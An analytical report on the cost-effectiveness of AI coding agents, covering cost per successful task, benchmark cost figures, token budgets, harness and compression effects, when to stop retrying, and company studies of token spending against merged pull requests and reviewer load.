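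*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early case for this kind of comparison. It ran coding agents five times each on 164 programming problems and plotted accuracy against cost, because a ranking by accuracy alone favors expensive agents even when they are only slightly more accurate. The paper also points out that a user can split tasks between two agents. Sending half the tasks to A and half to B costs $0.70 a task and solves 65%. A third agent that cost $0.75 and solved 60% would be on the frontier if the company could use only one agent, but splitting the tasks costs less and solves more.

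*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defined the expected cost of a correct answer, *C*/*p*, and compared it with the cost of hiring a human expert. If a model never solves a problem, its *C*/*p* is infinite, but the company would hire the expert instead. The researchers found that small models produced most of the savings on basic tasks, while complex problems needed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

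The most expensive model is often off the frontier. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared agents on nine benchmarks and found the costliest model on the frontier in only one. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. These models are now old. The choice of unit also affected the results, since Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier three times when the researchers measured tokens but only once when they measured dollars. Token counts aren't always comparable between models, either. Solovey reports that Anthropic's recent models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its older ones.

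### Current cost-per-task figures

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes costs for coding agents on hundreds of tasks, with three attempts at each. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines "cost per task" as the average price of an attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This corresponds to *C*, so dividing it by the success rate gives the cost of a success.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task and compared this with the costs of three other models in rounded percentages. The other costs in the table are calculated from those percentages, so they are approximate. The score at the time was an average success rate over three benchmarks. The last column includes the same $15 check as before.

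| Model, at maximum effort | Score | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | With a $15 check of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | $6.17 | $11.20 | $38.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | $7.09 | $11.40 | $35.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | $10.13 | $16.90 | $41.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | $11.82 | $19.10 | $43.30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cost about the same per success, within rounding. If a person has to check each attempt, Astra is clearly cheaper, as agent B was. The other two models are off the frontier because Astra was cheaper and scored at least as well. Astra's average lead over Sol came from terminal tasks and questions about code. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, Sol scored 72% and Astra 68%.

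Newer models have since changed the prices. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on a broader test of intelligence at about 15% of the cost per task. On the coding index, however, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, at token prices 20% lower. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Both new models still have settings on the coding frontier because they are cheap to run.

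Cost figures from different months are hard to compare. Solovey notes that Claude Opus 4.7 was cheaper per task than GPT-5.5 in May, at $4.10 against $4.82, but more expensive in August, at $5.63 against $5.05. Artificial Analysis had replaced one of the benchmark's three components in June, so the tasks had changed as well as the prices, although Solovey calls it the "same benchmark". It replaced another component in October, and again in November. The current version includes FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which assesses whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. An attempt that fails an essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. Because a successful attempt can score less than 100%, the overall score is no longer a plain success rate, and dividing cost by it will somewhat overstate the cost per success.

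Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* also bases its costs on pay-per-token prices, although many developers have subscriptions. A company on a subscription may get a different ranking, as may any company that tests the agents on its own code.

### Cost per merged pull request

A company can't run a benchmark on its everyday work, because no two tasks are the same and nobody has written hidden tests for them. Many companies already count merged pull requests, so an obvious substitute is to divide spending by that number.

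*Stop counting tokens, start counting what ships*, a sponsored article published in MIT Technology Review in November 2026, recommends this measure. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) attributes the article's claims to the magazine throughout, but discloses at the end that HPE produced the article and that the magazine's editorial staff did not write it. HPE sells servers for running AI models in-house, and the sponsored article advises companies to run routine coding work that way. It also cites HPE's own savings of 30 to 50% on token costs.

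The measure is still reasonable, and Uber uses a version of it for its automated agents. The article defines it as the total cost of AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes that pass review and merge. The total should include reviewers' work as well as tokens. A company that counts only tokens will again compare $0.80 with $1.25 and choose agent A, however much work that creates for its reviewers.

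Teams can easily inflate the number of pull requests. A team that spends $6,000 and merges 100 pull requests pays $60 for each. If it splits every change in two, it pays $30 for each but produces the same software. The average size of a pull request can also change without anyone trying to cheat. Unblocked, a software vendor, cites data from more than 500 companies in which AI-assisted pull requests added 88 lines on average, up from 75. If a company's pull requests grew that much, the same amount of code would yield fewer of them, so each would cost more.

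Lax review lowers the cost per merged change even more. With a careful $15 check, agent A costs $30.80 per merged change. If the reviewer instead spends $1 of time glancing at each attempt and approves everything, the cost falls to $1.40, but half of the merged changes don't work.

HPE's article recommends tracking rework and defects alongside the cost. Unblocked counts only pull requests that survive for a set period, but this measure still leaves out the damage from bad changes. If the team eventually reverses all of A's bad changes, the cost per surviving change is $2.80, which still looks like a large saving over $30.80. Adding a $500 loss for each bad change brings the true cost to $502.80 per surviving change. If the loss were small enough, the quick glance would be the better policy, and the break-even rule for review is based on that comparison.

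HPE's article points out that most of the cost of in-house servers comes upfront, so the cost per call falls as usage grows. If the servers cost $20,000 a month, a company pays $50 per merged pull request when it merges 400 and $25 when it merges 800. A team can therefore lower its cost per pull request by merging more changes, even ones that nobody needed.

Agents are easier to compare when the task and the reviewer stay the same. Insight Tech APAC (2026) gives the agent a specification for a complete feature. The agent writes the code, reviews it and opens a pull request. A Claude Opus model then reviews the request against the specification and asks for changes until it approves the request or the agent gives up. Only a feature that passes counts as merged. The reviewer can't become more lenient from one agent to the next, and an agent gains nothing by splitting up the work because only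 whole features are counted. But the result is the cost of getting Opus's approval, so it may favour agents whose coding style Opus tends to approve. A company would still need people to read a sample of the features that passed.

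## Do more tokens buy more solved tasks?

An agent can use more tokens on a task by reading more files, thinking for longer, rechecking its work or starting again after a failure. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether this helps, and later papers often cite it as evidence that extra tokens don't reliably help. It found that an agent's most expensive runs do no better than its moderately priced ones. But a company can't tell from this what would happen if it raised the budget. Several newer experiments set the budget directly, and in some of them agents solved more tasks when they had more to spend.

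### Sixteen thousand runs

Bai and colleagues gave eight models the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public code projects. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model tried every problem four times in the same harness, OpenHands, for a total of 16,000 runs.

Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. In a closer look at Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest expense in every phase, from setup to final checks.

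The researchers then ranked each model's four runs on a problem from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, so at least some of the extra tokens went to repeated work.

Models also differed in how many tokens they used. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest problems. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed another 100. They generally used more tokens on the ones they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve, so they keep searching.

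The benchmark's expert estimates of how long each problem would take a developer only weakly predicted token use. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Of the problems that experts put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Token budgets based on engineers' time estimates will therefore often be wrong.

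On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on the same task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The 30-fold difference in tokens mentioned in the study's abstract is the extreme. The abstract also says agentic coding uses 1,000 times the tokens of "code reasoning and code chat", but the body of the paper gives separate averages of 3,500 times the tokens of a single-round reasoning question and 1,200 times those of a longer chat about code. These ratios don't measure waste, since answering a question about code is a much smaller job than fixing a bug in a large project.

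### Why expensive runs look bad

Bai and colleagues let the agents decide when they had finished instead of giving some runs a bigger budget than others, so the cost of a run depended partly on how well it was going. Comparing runs on the same problem rules out harder problems as the reason some runs cost more, but those runs could still have had bad luck, such as a wrong early guess about where the bug is.

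Suppose an agent works in rounds that cost $1 each. Each round has a 30% chance of fixing the bug, and the agent stops when it succeeds or after four rounds.

| Final cost of the run | Share of runs | Success rate of these runs | Overall success rate if the limit were set here |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| $2 | 21% | 100% | 51% |
| $3 | 15% | 100% | 66% |
| $4 | 34% | 30% | 76% |

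Every increase in the limit leads to more solved tasks, and each extra success costs $1/0.3, or $3.33. When the runs are ranked by cost, the $4 runs look like a poor use of money because they include all the failures.

Real agents behave somewhat like this. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier research, that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. But the example can't explain why the cheapest of the four runs did slightly worse than the next cheapest. Perhaps some of the cheapest runs stopped before the agent had found the real problem. The repeated edits are ambiguous too, since they could cause a failure or be what an agent does once it is already stuck.

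The study's age is also a problem. Its models date from 2025, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data. A model that has partly memorized a fix gains little from a long investigation.

The same pattern appears on newer and much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), where the median run used 7.6 million tokens, ranked the runs within each task by token use. The 20% of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the 20% that used the most passed 8.3%. On one task, which involved rewriting code to use a different machine-learning library, the median passing run used 2.2 million tokens and the median failing run used 19.5 million. These rankings have the same weakness as the earlier one, so they are no better evidence of what a larger budget would do.

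### When researchers set the budget

Many models have a setting for how long they think before acting, and raising it is the most direct way to buy more tokens. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench Verified problems at low, high and maximum effort. A typical run cost 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum. On four of the problems, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of the runs that Smékal analysed. A third of those runs were at low effort, so the low-effort success rate on each of the four must have been at least 94%. Spending nearly five times as much could have added at most six percentage points. Maximum effort is mostly a waste on tasks this easy, though we can't infer much about harder ones from these results.

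A turn limit can also be too low. Smékal first limited every run to 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. Smékal then repeated those runs from the beginning with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 finished. A few might have finished within 60 turns the second time anyway, but the lower limit had mostly stopped runs that could have finished. It did so more often when the task description was short.

Agents can solve many more tasks if they retry. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a method for training agents to learn from their failed attempts. The trained agent solved 41.7% of tasks on the first attempt and 52.8% within two. With up to 11 attempts, stopping at the first success, it solved 70.7%. Without this training, the same model solved 61.1% within 11 attempts.

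Later successes take many more attempts, however. Of the tasks that failed the first attempt, 19% succeeded on the second. After that, the success rate averaged only about 5% per attempt. Of every 100 tasks, 47 were still unsolved after two rounds, and the agent solved 18 of those over the next nine. That is between 16 and 24 attempts for each extra task solved, compared with 2.4 in the first round.

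A company with a fixed budget can also choose between one long run and several short ones. *Infrathon* (2026) compares the two on tasks that involve making AI software run faster, with the same total GPU time for each. The long run beat the best of two or four shorter runs in nine of 12 comparisons, including all six with Astra but only three of six with Claude. On these tasks an agent can measure its own progress by timing the software, but an agent fixing a bug usually can't see the hidden tests, which may be why it gets less from extra time.

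Sepidband and colleagues instead tested agents that use fewer tokens. Their modified agent, FlowPlan, plans a repair on a diagram of the program's structure, then checks whether the edit made the planned change. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it used less than half the tokens of the ordinary agent and solved 46–47% of tasks, compared with 43%. Across all their tests, changes in success ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 4.5, and none was statistically significant. They also reran an earlier method that forbids the agent to run code while it works, which cut token use by 19–44%, again with no significant change in success.

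So an agent can waste many tokens even when its budget is not too high. In the ordinary Haiku runs on SWE-bench Pro, about two-thirds of the tokens came after the first substantial edit, when the agent was rereading and retesting its work. But a company should be careful about saving money by banning agents from running tests. The benchmark ran its own tests on every result afterwards, and a company without such tests would leave that checking to its reviewers.

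### The same model in a different harness

The harness affects cost even when the model stays the same. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research institute imec ran 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro through three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Pi. It used two models on rented GPUs, so the cost depends on how long the machines ran.

| Model and harness | Solved, of 64 | Input tokens | GPU cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
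|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex | 33 | 192 million | $22.80 | $0.36 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code | 32 | 480 million | $45.00 | $0.70 | $1.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Pi | 32 | 366 million | $45.00 | $0.70 | $1.41 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Codex | 31 | 331 million | $9.40 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code | 33 | 446 million | $10.26 | $0.16 | $0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Pi | 28 | 349 million | $10.16 | $0.16 | $0.36 |

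imec reports that the choice can double the cost of a resolved task from $0.35 to $0.70. Those figures are actually the cost per attempt, because they divide the total by all 64 tasks. The cost per success went from $0.69 to $1.41. The doubling is real, but it happened with only one of the two models. With Qwen, Codex and Claude Code cost almost the same per success.

With GLM, Pi used 24% fewer input tokens than Claude Code but cost the same, because cost depended on running time and the two took equally long. A company that rents its own GPUs should therefore compare harnesses by time. For customers who pay by the token, Agarwal and colleagues cite an Insight Services APAC blog comparison in which the cost of a merged feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model.

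A faulty update can matter more than the choice of harness. In imec's tests, a bug in one version of Claude Code cut the cached share of input from 97% to 30%. If cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, that would make the input bill for the same work almost six times as large. One or two of Pi's agents repeatedly got stuck, in some cases printing the same two sentences until the four-hour limit. imec left those runs out of its figures, so Pi's real cost was higher than the table shows.

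### Clearer instructions and cleaner code

Smékal also varied how much the agent knew about the task. The full specification had eight sections, including requirements, edge cases and examples of correct behaviour. Cutting it to a short user story, which describes only what the user needs and why, raised the cost by 29.7%. That estimate is imprecise (90% interval 5 to 59%), and the increase ranged from 13% on one problem to 115% on another. The success rate hardly changed, but most of the problems were too easy for it to change much.

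Longer specifications aren't always better. Removing any one of five sections, including the requirements and the success criteria, made no measurable difference to the cost, but removing the concrete examples increased the number of turns by 7%. At low effort, pasting in the output of the failing tests without explanation was the cheapest option on four of the five problems. An engineer who wants to save tokens should probably start with a failing test or an example of the right answer instead of filling in a long template.

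The tidiness of the existing code has a smaller effect. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in tidiness. They ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times per task on each version of the code. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, but on the cleaner code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

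The saving varied widely from task to task. With the cleaner code, the agent used anywhere from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more, and it used fewer on only 16 of the 27 main tasks. On six control tasks, where the relevant code was the same on both sides, it used 3.8% more tokens in the cleaner repositories, so a difference of 7% isn't far above the noise. Tidying seemed to help most when a change crossed several modules. Where tidying had split one long function into many small ones, the agent sometimes had more places to read.

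Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code analyser they used to define cleanliness. Even if the 7% saving is right, it comes to only about $220 per developer per year, based on Anthropic's average of $13 per developer per active day. That is too little to justify cleaning up code, though a company might have other good reasons to do it.

### Removing tokens can raise the bill

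Since agents reread so much text, shortening it might save money. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested this in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, comparing Claude Code with and without three add-ons in 2,908 runs across 103 tasks. RTK shortens the output of commands before the model reads it. RTK-ML is an experimental version that also ranks search results by relevance. Headroom rewrites what passes between the agent and the model provider.

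| Setup | Tool output removed | Change in bill | Success rate | Cost per success, relative to Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | – | – | 96.2% | 1.00 |
| RTK | 1.3% | −2.7% | 96.4% | 0.97 |
| RTK-ML | 38.4% | +6.8% | 97.5% | 1.05 |
| Headroom | Not measured | +48.4% | 97.8% | 1.46 |

RTK-ML removed 38.4% of the tool output, but tool output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, so this would save about 1.3% if nothing else changed. However, the agent sometimes had to search again or investigate what was missing, and the average run grew from 4.46 turns to 4.69. Each added turn re-sends the whole context.

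This doesn't show that trimming generally raises bills by 7%. Most of the removed text came from a few tasks. In 87 of the 100 tasks that Weinberger and Hozez examined individually, RTK-ML removed less than 0.1% of the output, and across tasks the amount removed was almost unrelated to the change in cost. The runs were also very short. In a 40-turn session, tool output would make up more of the context and the agent would reread it more often. But in a separate experiment with longer sessions, RTK made no clear difference to the cost, an earlier experimental build raised it by 6.5%, and Headroom raised it by 61%.

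Compression can also prevent the agent from completing a task. In a smaller test, the model had one chance to write an edit and couldn't search again. The edit had to quote the existing lines exactly. Compressing the context cut the cost by 59%, but only 15 of 40 edits could be applied to the code, down from 27. The compressor had changed or removed lines the model needed to quote.

The standing text that the harness sends on every call is a more promising target. In the short runs, instructions and tool definitions accounted for about 75% of the cost. A company can often switch off tools it doesn't need, although Weinberger and Hozez treat this part of the cost as something the user can't change. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) identifies cutting tools as the most reliable saving, because it removes the same block of text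 from every turn. Compressing file contents saved only about 2% per turn at first, but its effect accumulated and overtook the saving from fewer tools at around the sixth turn.

The best tokens to cut depend on the price list. Output was 2.7% of the tokens and 51% of the cost in Smékal's runs, but about 10% of the cost in Weinberger and Hozez's. Using fewer turns saves money in either case, because it reduces both output and the rereading of earlier context.

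### Forecasting the cost of a task

A company could avoid some wasteful spending if it knew in advance which tasks would be expensive. Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate how many tokens they would need by inspecting the code, without attempting a fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens.

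These estimates depended on a worked example in the prompt. Without one, most models didn't follow the instructions properly, and the best correlation for the two that did was 0.21. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but forecasts from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. A model's estimate might be good enough to flag a job as likely to be expensive, but not to set the job's budget.

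Smékal got better forecasts by running the new task once. The method first estimates from other tasks how much more a vague description or a higher effort setting usually costs. One 11-cent run of the new task then shows whether that task is generally cheap or expensive. The median error fell from 161% to 36%, and the correlation with the cost of individual runs rose from 0.08 to 0.72. That is much higher than 0.39, but the experiment had only five tasks. Their typical costs differed tenfold, so even a rough estimate of each task's typical cost would give a high correlation.

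The trial run usually solves the task, so the forecast is useful only if the company will run similar work again, such as a nightly job that updates dependencies. For a one-off bug, the company may as well start with a cheap attempt and see if it works.

### When to stop

Suppose a solved task is worth *V*, and *C* and *h* are again the costs of an attempt and of checking it. If *p* is now the chance of success given that all the earlier attempts failed, another attempt is worth making when

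*pV* > *C* + *h*

The success rates in *FC-SWE* show how much the cost of checking matters. Suppose each solved task saves $100 of engineering work and each attempt costs $1 in tokens.

| Attempt | Chance of success if earlier attempts failed | Expected value | Cost with a free automatic test | Cost with a $15 human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | $42 | $1 | $16 |
| Second | 19% | $19 | $1 | $16 |
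| Third to eleventh, on average | 5% | $5 | $1 | $16 |

The company should keep retrying well past the second attempt if it has a reliable automatic test, but stop after two if a person has to read each result. A single retry limit would therefore not suit every team. A company would need to replace the percentages with its own.

Some failures are easy to detect during an attempt. One run in *SWE-Marathon* made the same tool call 877 times in a row, and most harnesses in that study had runs with ten or more identical consecutive calls. A harness can count these calls and stop the run without judging the quality of the work. This would catch only the worst cases, since duplicate reads and edits that changed nothing made up 6 to 18% of tool use.

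For everything else, a hard limit should be well above normal use. Sepidband and colleagues capped their SWE-bench runs at 80 turns, $2 or 25 minutes, whichever came first, and graded whatever patch existed then. In Smékal's experiment, a budget of 1.9 times the forecast would have covered the average cost in 90% of the settings. Individual runs vary around that average, so a limit on a single run would have to be somewhat higher.

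Getting an agent to stop when it has finished is harder. Sepidband and colleagues tested EET, a method that encourages the agent to stop once it reports enough confidence in its repair. EET saved about 10% of tokens with Haiku on two benchmarks but didn't significantly change token use with the stronger Sonnet 5. FlowPlan's check of the edit against the plan saved more tokens in every setting. EET raised Sonnet's success rate on SWE-bench Pro from 52.5% to 63.3% with almost the same number of tokens, possibly because it also gives the agent notes from earlier repairs.

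A company that runs several attempts in parallel can also abandon the weak ones early. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a model judged eight attempts at each problem from their opening steps and picked the most promising. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, judging the first 20 steps gave a success rate 1.4 points higher than the best method that read complete runs, and used 85% fewer tokens. With Qwen 3.6 27B, the judge needed 40 steps to beat the best full-run method, and used only 26% fewer tokens. Waiting for 60 steps gave the highest success rate with both models, so stopping attempts very early will lose some that would have worked.

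## Do bigger token budgets buy more software?

Engineers who use more tokens tend to produce more code, but their output rises far more slowly than their spending. The company studies below followed engineers for weeks or years. None assigned budgets at random, so they show how spending and output are correlated but not how much a bigger budget would increase output.

### Comparing an engineer's weeks

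In a study published in November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks. The company's internal gateway counts the tokens in every coding-agent call, and the researchers matched these counts to each engineer's commits. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, usually smaller than a pull request. JetBrains had no spending target, and token use at the 90th percentile was 71 times that at the 10th.

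The simplest analysis compares engineers with each other. Suppose Ana uses four times as many tokens as Ben and makes twice as many commits. The tokens may have helped, but Ana's job may also involve many small changes, and she might make twice as many commits as Ben without any agent. The researchers therefore also checked whether each engineer made more commits in weeks when they used more tokens than usual. Ana's skill, role and team are the same from week to week, so they can't explain a difference between her weeks. The researchers also adjusted for anything that affected all engineers in a given week, such as a new model.

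Engineers who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues made about 8% more commits. When engineers used twice their usual tokens in a week, they made about 10% more commits than usual (95% interval 2 to 25%). When they made twice their usual commits in a week, they used about 20% more tokens. If tokens rose in proportion to work, all of these figures would be near 100%.

Commits are a rough measure of work, which could hide a stronger relationship. When the researchers used lines of code to correct for this, the 20% figure rose to about 40%, still far from proportional. Delays didn't explain the gap either, because tokens and commits were most closely correlated on the same day, and the correlation disappeared after about four working days.

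Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. An engineer's role and team did not help predict their spending. The big spenders were mostly the same people throughout the five weeks, so token use looks more like a working habit than a response to the week's workload.

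### The spending that output doesn't explain

The researchers tried to estimate what share of token use was unrelated to the week's commits. Only 4% of tokens were used in weeks when the engineer committed nothing, but tokens used in weeks with commits can also go to work that never becomes a commit. So they estimated how token use rises with commits and used that curve to predict how many tokens each engineer would use in a week with none. Summed over all weeks, this baseline was about two fifths of all tokens.

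The two-fifths figure is meant as an upper limit, since it includes tokens that support code an engineer writes by hand, for example when the agent explains an unfamiliar module. The figure also depends on the shape of the curve. The two shapes the researchers trusted gave 39% and 42%, while two others gave 63% and 89%. The researchers had good reason to reject the higher figures, because those curves predicted much more spending in weeks without commits than actually occurred.

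Engineers spend some of their tokens on work other than coding. JetBrains surveyed 412 employees about their AI tools, and technical staff completed 197 evaluations of the two main coding agents. In 89% of the evaluations where they answered the question, staff had used the agent that week for something other than coding. The most common uses were analysing data (52%), brainstorming (49%), research (44%) and planning (39%). In 58% of evaluations, staff said the agent had let them do something in the past month that they would otherwise have skipped. One respondent had fixed a bug "despite having no prior knowledge of that codebase".

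This is a reasonable defence of the spending, but the 89% is a share of evaluations, not tokens, so an engineer who asked one planning question counts the same as one who spent the whole week on research. Respondents also described waste, and about half of the 67 who explained what had wasted their time mentioned wrong or low-quality output.

Nobody can separate exploration from waste in these data. The gateway records when a call happened, which model it used and how many tokens it took, but not what it was for. An afternoon spent on a prototype that changes a design can therefore leave the same record as one in which an agent makes no progress. The researchers also couldn't match survey answers to usage, because the survey was anonymous.

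In weeks when engineers used more tokens than their commits would predict, 31% of calls came in sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in their other weeks. Long sessions resend a long history with every call, so some of the extra tokens may have gone to reprocessing that history rather than to any additional work.

### Busy weeks and easy weeks

The 10% could be too high or too low, even though it comes from comparing each engineer's own weeks, because engineers choose when to use agents. A deadline could raise both tokens and commits, making tokens look more useful than they were. A week stuck on one difficult bug could raise tokens and lower commits, making tokens look less useful.

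*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. To try to account for busy weeks, it compared weeks in which engineers spent similar amounts of time in coding tools and web browsers. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in their weeks of heaviest use. The difference between moderate and heavy use was therefore very small.

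The researchers also tested whether a general burst of enthusiasm for AI or a team deadline could explain the result. An engineer's use of Copilot in Word, Excel and other office programs hardly predicted that engineer's pull requests, and use of the coding tool hardly predicted teammates' pull requests. Both explanations are therefore less likely, but an unusually easy set of tasks could still produce the same pattern.

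A later Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), covers agents closer to today's. It estimated that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain hadn't clearly faded by the end of April. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five or more days.

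The apparent increase in returns with use may partly reflect how much people worked. Someone on leave for half the week can't use an agent on five days and will probably merge less too. Heilman and colleagues point out that counting days of use largely measures days spent coding. All the researchers on both papers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Both papers suggest using an agent is worth something, but neither measured tokens, so they can't show how much an engineer should spend.

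### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on tokens.

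| | Before | April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 (January–April 2025) | 44.3 | 2.09-fold |
| Claude Code spending per developer per month | $42 (July 2025) | $856 | 20-fold |

The two rows start at different times. Between July 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, while spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, from roughly $1.60 to $19. The true increase in AI spending was probably smaller, because the figures leave out Cursor, which many developers were using in 2025 and the company dropped in February 2026. Some of the growth in Claude Code spending therefore replaced spending on Cursor.

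Even after a tenfold rise, a token bill of $856 a month is only about 3.4% of the cost of an engineer who costs $300,000 a year. If the extra pull requests were worth having, AI would need to have caused only a small share of them to cover that bill.

The mandate seems to have done little. After allowing for each developer's own use of AI, He and colleagues found that output was only about 10% higher after the announcement, and in a fuller model the difference vanished. Output rose instead when individual developers started using the tools, by about 12% at first and more with further use, reaching 1.46 times the level expected without AI by April 2026. To estimate these gains, the researchers compared each developer before and after adoption with colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

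The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at about the same time. Better models and automated reviewers may have caused some of it, so He and colleagues put AI's total contribution between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the estimated gain averaged over all months after adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The methods that gave the lowest estimates compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, and few of those remained by 2026.

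Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users saw no gain. The researchers treat this comparison as descriptive because productive developers may simply find more work for an agent. It therefore doesn't establish that light users should use more tokens.

A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count. The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features roughly doubled and those for bug fixes rose 2.6-fold. Some of the fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code, but the researchers couldn't check because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

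### The load on reviewers

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
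| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment. Together, the shares and the growth in volume suggest that the number of pull requests without any written human comment rose roughly fourfold.

He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes barely changed, and developers were not disproportionately likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But these measures would miss many faults, including ones that take months to cause trouble. The number of merged pull requests also became harder to interpret, because in April 2026 a colleague was much less likely to have read and commented on the merged code.

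Reviewers' time doesn't appear in the token bill either. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. If a company buys more tokens without adding review capacity, pull requests may wait longer or get less careful reviews.

More code also doesn't guarantee more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that successive generations of AI tools had raised commits by a cumulative 180%. The gain in releases was much smaller. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total usage. They attribute this to the steps that still depend on people.

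### Average and marginal return

The average return on tokens is the total result divided by total spending. A budget should depend instead on the marginal return, which is the additional result from a little more spending. The two can be very different, as in this invented example of one engineer's month:

| Tokens | Pull requests merged | Token cost per pull request | Cost of each extra pull request |
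|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | – | – |
| $200 | 26 | $7.69 | $33 |
| $800 | 28 | $28.57 | $300 |

If a pull request is worth $150 to the company, the first $200 is very well spent, but the next $600 is not worth spending. The average of $28.57 per pull request makes the $800 budget look like a bargain because it includes 20 pull requests that the engineer would have merged anyway.

The same problem affects the best-known figures on token use, which come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking AI spending and engineering output. Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026. Merged pull requests rose from 0.77 a week at the lowest level of token use to 2.15 a week at the highest. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and developers in the top tenth used about 69 million.

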